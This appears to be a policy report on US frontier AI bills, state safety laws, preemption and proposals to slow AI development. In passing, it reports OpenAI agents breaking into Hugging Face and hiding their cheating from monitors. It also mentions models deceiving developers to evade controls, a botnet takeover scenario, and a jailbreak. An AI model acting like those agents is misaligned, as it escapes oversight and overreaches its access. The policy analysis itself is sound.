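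The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its agents on 27 June, but staff found out what the agents had been doing only after another alert on 19 July. OpenAI could argue that the period began on 19 July, two days before it announced the breach. A company that investigates alarms slowly would therefore get more time to report than one that investigates them immediately. OpenAI might also argue that it had nothing to report, because the bill does not define "loss of control" and staff could have stopped the agents at any time if they had known what the agents were doing.

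Within weeks, the break-in led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, to seek added language on containing models, and he hoped for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The July text requires developers to say how they secure their weights against theft but sets no standard for sandboxes.

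Employees are often the first to know that a company has ignored a warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because the bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident confidentially. But it has no similar channel for reporting that a company misled its auditor, and it does not protect employees from being fired for speaking up. The June draft did include whistleblower protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

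### What an IVO would decide

The annual auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises, while an IVO would have the harder job of judging whether those promises are good enough. A company that followed a weak framework perfectly could pass its audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

The IVO would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as released models. It would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not ask for a softer version first. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report the change.

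Its standard is whether the company's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this could excuse a company from taking cheap precautions. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an average loss of $10 billion. The model would meet the standard without a $100 million repair that halved the risk, even though the repair would save $5 billion on average. A better standard would also take into account whether further precautions are worth their cost.

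The larger weakness is that the July text does not require a company to adopt the IVO's recommendations after a bad report. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The company could meet its duty to respond by saying that it intends to do nothing. The public summary would embarrass it, and customers or investors might object, but the government could not order a correction under this bill unless the danger was both catastrophic and imminent. A power to order specific repairs for less urgent problems would add a remedy between publicity and a shutdown.

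### From a finding to a court

Suppose Birch's IVO concludes that a fault in the filters on Birch's newest model lets customers get unpublished help with a biological weapon, and that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The timeline below assumes that the secretary of commerce acts quickly at first and that both sides then use most of the time the bill allows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO reaches its conclusion |
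| 3 | The 72-hour deadline for referring the case to the secretary |
| 4 | The secretary suspends the model with a provisional order, explaining in writing why there was no time for notice |
| 14 | Birch asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 44 | The secretary's deadline for deciding the case after the hearing |
| 47 | The secretary issues a final order with written findings |
| 48 | Birch sues in the federal district court in Washington |
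| 58 | The court's deadline for setting a schedule |
| 137 | The final order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding |

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so without a final order this one would have lapsed on day 49. Birch could have shortened the wait by asking for a hearing immediately, because the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly on fresh findings. Breaking either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

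Anthropic had none of these protections in June. It got no details of the security concern and no hearing. Birch would see the evidence, and the secretary would have to prove that the evidence justified the order and lift the order once the danger had passed. Restrictions can apply only to certain customers or uses, so the government would not have to block a whole model because of one faulty filter.

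However, the courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional grounds. In this example, Birch waits 43 days for the right to sue, more than twice as long as Fable 5 was suspended. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, Birch could challenge it only on constitutional grounds, though the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves the secretary considerable discretion. A hearing before a judge within the first two weeks would limit the damage from a mistaken order without delaying a justified one.

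The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export order on those grounds. It would also make restrictions harder to justify. For example, the Amazon jailbreak probably could not have met the test if, as Anthropic reported, weaker models could do the same tasks. An agency might still avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as an ordinary concern about foreign intelligence.

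Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would first have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports Bullock's view that the draft is "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Going to a judge first protects a developer better against political pressure, which Anthropic has good reason to fear, but it leaves the model available until the judge rules. The draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

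### Private assessors or government examiners?

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of private assessors, arguing that the technology changes faster than any fixed set of rules. The argument is persuasive on expertise because private bodies can pay more than the civil service, and the FRONTIER Act lets them subcontract biology or cybersecurity to specialists. Organisations such as METR and SecureBio already do similar work. But experts can still make mistakes. For example, tests that Irregular built for Claude were misconfigured.

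Government examiners have better access to secrets than private assessors. They can hold security clearances, compare companies with one another, and use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons that a private assessor may never see. The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline in November, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Federal bank supervisors similarly base examiners at the largest banks. Finding and paying these evaluators is difficult.

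The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its present budget. The July bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, review incidents and license the IVOs, but the only money it provides is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. Private assessment doesn't solve the government's staffing problem, because officials still need enough expertise to recognise a bad assessor.

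The main objection to private assessors is that the developers they assess pay them. The bill bans any link between an annual auditor's pay and its findings, and forbids the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. For IVOs, it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. But the developer still chooses its IVO and can switch to another next time. If six very large developers shared three IVOs equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. An IVO would therefore have a financial reason to avoid a harsh report, even if its contract didn't tie its pay to the result.

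The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO an opposing incentive. It can lose the licence if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. It therefore has a strong reason to record problems in writing. The bill weakens another incentive by making IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some immunity, few firms would take on work where one error could cost billions, but such broad protection leaves the licensing office with nearly all the responsibility for holding IVOs to account. A serious failure may also come too late for the loss of a licence to matter.

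Experimental evidence indicates that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. In a two-year trial in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

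The comparison gives some support for having the government assign IVOs and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. That support is limited because nobody can directly check whether a company's precautions against a rare disaster are adequate in the way that an inspector can remeasure a chimney. The bill does let the under secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would help with claims about a model's abilities.

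Government examiners don't depend on developers for business, but they answer to politicians. The administration that would appoint them spent much of 2026 in a dispute with one of the companies they would examine. An IVO is harder for the White House to influence, although an official who can revoke its licence still has some power over it. On balance, assigned private assessors look more practical for routine work, with government specialists handling classified questions. Congress can change who pays assessors with a short law, which is easier than finding several hundred experienced government examiners.

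Capacity is a problem for both approaches. The bill doesn't require very large developers to retain an IVO until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If the department took its full 180 days to write the rules and another 90 to license an IVO, the duty would begin about 21 months after the bill became law, and the first report could come six months after that. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. If no qualified body applied, the duty would never begin. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked for clearer auditing provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

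### The November revision

Trahan has since begun to revise the bill. On 19 November her office released a summary of the updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen the duty to report incidents and narrow the bill's effect on state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

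The revision would also require developers to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to develop its own successors largely without people. This work happens inside a company, often long before a release. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have passed an early-warning threshold for automating research, so the requirement could matter soon. Whether it would cover a company like Cedar depends on which tier it applies to.

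Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both favoured disclosure and third-party audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped that HB9925 would get a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

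A new version would compete with a Senate bill on catastrophic risks that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain while one party controls Congress and the other controls the White House.

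## What do the laws already in force require, and should federal law override the states?

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will join them on 1 January 2027. Congress must therefore decide whether a federal law should add to the state rules or replace them. The three state laws require developers to report serious incidents and explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but none lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

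### Four sets of rules

The state laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. It must summarise its risk assessments for each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

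New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law. It also added an ownership statement, in which a privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. All large developers share the cost of running the scheme.

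Illinois copied most of this. It also became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The Act requires developers of these models to test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A code of practice fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another adequate way of complying.

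| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, "in detail" | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the regulator under the code |
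| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
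| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the main duties a year later | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

In Illinois, the ownership statements and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for incident reports, so those also start in 2027.

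Europe's rules are broader than any of the American ones. According to CSIS, they cover more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. Europe's fines can also be much larger. A developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion could be fined €600 million there. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million in California, and $3 million in New York or Illinois for a developer that has broken the law before.

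In New York and Illinois, the fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers. A laboratory that trains an enormous model but sells almost nothing must still report incidents, though it faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

### What counts as an incident

The definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than the reporting deadlines. It is narrow and is the same in all three states. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but hurt nobody with them, the developer would probably not have to tell California. The European code treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach, which the developer must report within five days.

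The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the definition poorly, because it did too little harm. One remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that its agents' attempts to hide their cheating did not qualify.

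The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the first federal draft, in June, dropped the requirement of actual harm. A federal law could therefore require more than state laws do on the point where they are weakest.

### A thin framework is enough

California's law has been in force for eleven months. It has changed the large developers' paperwork little, because they had mostly been publishing safety frameworks already and the law accepts a system card in place of a separate report. But a developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, now also breaks the law.

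The law's weak point is the quality of the frameworks companies publish. In July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI complained that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, sees no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors under this law.

This is because the statute requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as danger thresholds, the security of weights and the use of outside testers, but sets no minimum for any of them. It also gives developers a legal reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test every model for three weeks, and another promises to use outside testers where appropriate. If each releases a model after one team has tested it for a week, only the first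 has broken the law.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the bill a step forward when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, but he also wanted "actual transparency" in reporting, stronger minimum thresholds and technically robust outside evaluations (Fortune, 2025).

New York tried to close the gap by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and by letting an office in its Department of Financial Services write further rules. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies very rigorously. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and will review its internal controls, but the Act doesn't require them to judge whether the precautions are adequate, so a weak framework could pass.

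California has since moved towards outside checks. According to CIO Dive, Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, one setting out how verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and the other creating a registry of AI auditors. In New York, a bill introduced by Senator Andrew Gounardes and published by the New York State Senate would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

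Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether incident reporting works, because all three states exempt the reports from public records laws and officials will publish only anonymised totals. New York's first totals are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can choose how far this preemption goes. It can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that still allows stricter state rules, or a ceiling, which overrides the stricter rules too.

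If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft would have done, a developer that discovered one at noon on 1 March would have until 16 March to tell the federal government. If the federal law were a floor, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply, and the developer would also have to tell New York by noon on 4 March. If it were a ceiling, New York's deadline would no longer apply, and the developer would not have to report the incident to anyone until 16 March unless lives were in danger.

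That comparison is easy because both rules measure the same thing in days, but others would be harder. Illinois requires a public summary of each audit, whereas a federal law might require a more thorough assessment that only officials could read. Until a court decided which was stricter, a developer would be wise to obey both.

### Eighteen months of attempts

The first serious attempt at preemption set no federal standards. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators tied the ban to broadband money and at one point offered to shorten it to five years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort. According to The Dispatch, 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she hadn't known it was in the bill when she voted for it.

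On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, arguing that China does not regulate AI province by province. The Senate clearly rejected overriding state law without federal rules to replace it, but the vote is much weaker evidence of how senators would vote on a proposal that included such rules.

President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, required the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can direct lawsuits and put pressure on state budgets, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that objection within days, according to Broadband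 Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Lawsuits may still push states to weaken their AI laws, even without a ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. Businesses had also objected to the original law, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

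On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override existing and future state laws. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

### The Great American AI Act

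Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, made the first bipartisan offer in June with a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have created federal duties on transparency, incident reports and audits. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws of general application and regulated what happens once a model is in use. The federal audits would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them.

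Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* also quotes the industry group NetChoice, which supported the effort in general but disliked its "aggressive auditing regime".

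The number of state laws the draft would have displaced is harder to determine than either side admitted. The draft defined "development" to include setting training objectives, adjusting a model's weights and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, regardless of what it nominally regulates. The Supreme Court took that approach to a California ban on the sale of some pork. Only the federal government could regulate how slaughterhouses operate, and the court held that the sales ban effectively did so.

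The same reasoning could also displace state laws on matters other than catastrophic risk. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and California's requirement that developers summarise their training data. It might also have displaced state laws protecting children from harmful chatbots, if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock worried more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the models will be more capable.

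### Matching what Congress takes with what it gives

Bullock's position lies between the two camps. He called the June draft's safety provisions the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged the draft harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk only if it imposes strong federal duties on the same three subjects. Everything else, including child safety, would stay with the states.

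Bullock's case for federal rules rests mainly on regulatory expertise, not companies' convenience. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical regulations, while Illinois's law gives state officials no explicit power to write any. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which Bullock thinks is too vague to stop them from competing for clients by being lenient. He also thinks the federal government will need trained regulators if AI becomes much more dangerous, and that it can't assemble them in a few months.

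The FRONTIER Act came close to his formula. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the same three areas. It would not affect general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing.

The weakness of one-to-one preemption is that a federal law can displace a much stronger state law on the same subject. The June draft and New York's law both covered incident reports, but the draft's deadline was much weaker. The FRONTIER Act sets a shorter deadline, which fixes that case but not the general problem. If federal assessors turned out to be lax, no state could tighten the rules until Congress acted.

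Trahan's November revision would turn section 9(b) into a floor. States could then keep or pass more protective laws on all three subjects.

### One rulebook or several?

Technology companies argue that a single rulebook would be cheaper to follow and would let AI spread faster. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned after California enacted its AI law that start-ups could not cope with "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes". In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

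About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI, so the total isn't mainly what companies spend on compliance. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the total rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slowed adoption only a tenth as much as Wagener assumes, and tax revenue changed in proportion, the saving would fall to about $95 billion.

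The $600 billion estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, on many subjects. Only a handful deal with catastrophic risk, so the estimate is almost no help in deciding whether Congress should displace the three frontier laws. McCune's warning about start-ups also doesn't fit these three laws well, given their compute and revenue thresholds.

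The patchwork of state laws is so far a modest burden for the largest developers. A company can meet most of the three states' requirements by writing one framework that satisfies New York's "in detail" standard, reporting every incident within 72 hours and hiring one auditor for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three laws have in effect created a national standard. The remaining burden is duplication, such as separate ownership statements and fees in New York and Illinois.

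Two of the states also allow compliance with federal law to replace some or all of their own requirements. New York can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, provided they send the state a copy. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law in place of its whole Act, if that law had equivalent reporting and independent audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication by passing a strong law, without overriding the states.

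The industry has a stronger argument about future laws than about current ones. Massachusetts and Michigan are considering bills on frontier AI, and Michigan's would require audits. New York's regulators could also add requirements of their own at any time. Complying with five states' different auditing standards would cost much more than complying with one, and the extra audits might find little that the first had missed.

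The states' main reply is that no federal rule yet exists. Before signing Illinois's law, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, enough to change how a company behaves everywhere (Dougherty, 2026).

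State legislation has also given Congress material for a federal law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed the state's first bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. A lighter version passed a year later, and the June draft copied some of that version's transparency provisions almost word for word. CSIS argues that such experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle to one.

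The states acted first, but they aren't suited to the whole job. They have no classified intelligence about foreign attackers, and their fines are too small to worry a company with billions in revenue. These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but not to cancel the state duties before federal officials have shown that their own requirements work, especially since Illinois's audits are due to begin in January 2028 and nobody knows when a federal system would be ready.

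On the merits, a federal floor is the safer choice for now, and one-to-one preemption would be reasonable once federal audits and reporting are in place and at least as strict as the states'. But a floor gives the industry little it doesn't already have. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan's revision removes most of it. The revision may suit the Democratic House that meets in January, but it could still lose the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.

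## Should development itself be slowed or halted?

State laws, testing bills and audits leave companies free to build more capable models, provided they take precautions. In the autumn of 2026, employees and then the heads of leading AI companies argued that precautions could not keep up with the current pace of development. There are four separate proposals for responding to this problem, though people often call any of them a "pause".

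| Proposal | What it would restrict | What could continue | Supporters include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary slowdown | How fast companies make models more capable | Training and releases, at a slower pace | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman |
| Shutdown duty | Powerful systems that a developer cannot throttle, suspend or turn off | Everything else, at any speed | House members of both parties |
| Temporary pause | Development of more advanced models, until a condition is met | Use of existing models | Bernie Sanders, the campaign group Irreplaceable |
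| Permanent ban | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities | Less capable AI | Bernie Sanders |

### A resignation and an essay

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to government because all the companies might prefer a slower race, but any company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

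On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models, most of it at OpenAI. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10 per cent.

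Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had no stake in promoting the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to if the race continued. His resignation is good evidence of what some people inside these companies believe, but it does not reveal misconduct, and their estimates of extinction risk are as uncertain as anyone else's.

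Four days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei thought that more capable agents, no better aligned than the ones involved in the break-in, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

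He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or other dangerous behaviour. Current models provide plenty to study, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
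2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step needs government help partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

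*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported the day before the essay that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff. Within hours of the essay, Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release.

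They gave up little by agreeing, and each had other interests. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out. The companies' later actions are better evidence of how serious they were.

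### What the companies have done since

Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September after poor results in alignment tests. But both companies released new flagship models in November, and OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August.

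Anthropic announced its first real delay on 30 November, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, more than 100 more were following, and Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

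Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each new model with the help of the last. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle cuts the number of cycles from about six a year to five. If AI later shortened the work to five days, the same wait would cut the number from 73 a year to 19. The rule therefore slows development only a little at the present pace, but much more if development suddenly speeds up. It doesn't limit how much better each model can be than the last, and a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

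Critics wanted more than Amodei's plan offered. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock liked many of the proposals but thought Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. The only federal bill it had promoted was its own October draft, which would override some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophe.

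Amodei now says that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and should leave companies liable for harm they negligently cause. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him on both points with approval. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong bills anyway, and its response to bills in the new Congress will soon test that prediction.

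Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Anthropic's waiting period limits the speed of AI development instead of its eventual capability.

### Keeping an off switch

A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said that if people cannot turn off a rogue system, they might as well move to a South Pacific island "and wait for the apocalypse", according to The Straits Times.

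People who oppose any slowdown can support this bill because it does not limit what a company builds. Companies largely have the ability to shut down models on their own servers already. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within seven hours of the government's letter in June. The options to throttle or suspend a model are useful because a complete shutdown could cut off hospitals and other customers that depend on it.

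A shutdown switch is useless if nobody knows when to use it, as OpenAI found during the Hugging Face break-in. A shutdown law would need to require monitoring, with someone on duty who has the authority to act on an alarm. The switch also could not shut down a stolen or published copy of a model's weights, so it works only with good security.

### Who wants a halt?

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The pause has no fixed length, so it would in effect be permanent if Congress never agreed on rules.

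Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, which launched its freeze campaign in December. He told the Associated Press, in a story published by CityNews, that a halt would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in introducing proposals to slow AI down, according to the same story. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called in September for a special session of Congress on AI, against the wishes of her party's Speaker. She was calling for urgent action rather than a halt. President Trump rejected even Amodei's milder plan.

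In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that safe AI is possible, that its benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

### Is the extra time worth its cost?

Supporters of a halt say that safety research and law both need time, and that some harms cannot be undone. Opponents answer that delay also does permanent harm, because cures come too late for some patients. The father of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

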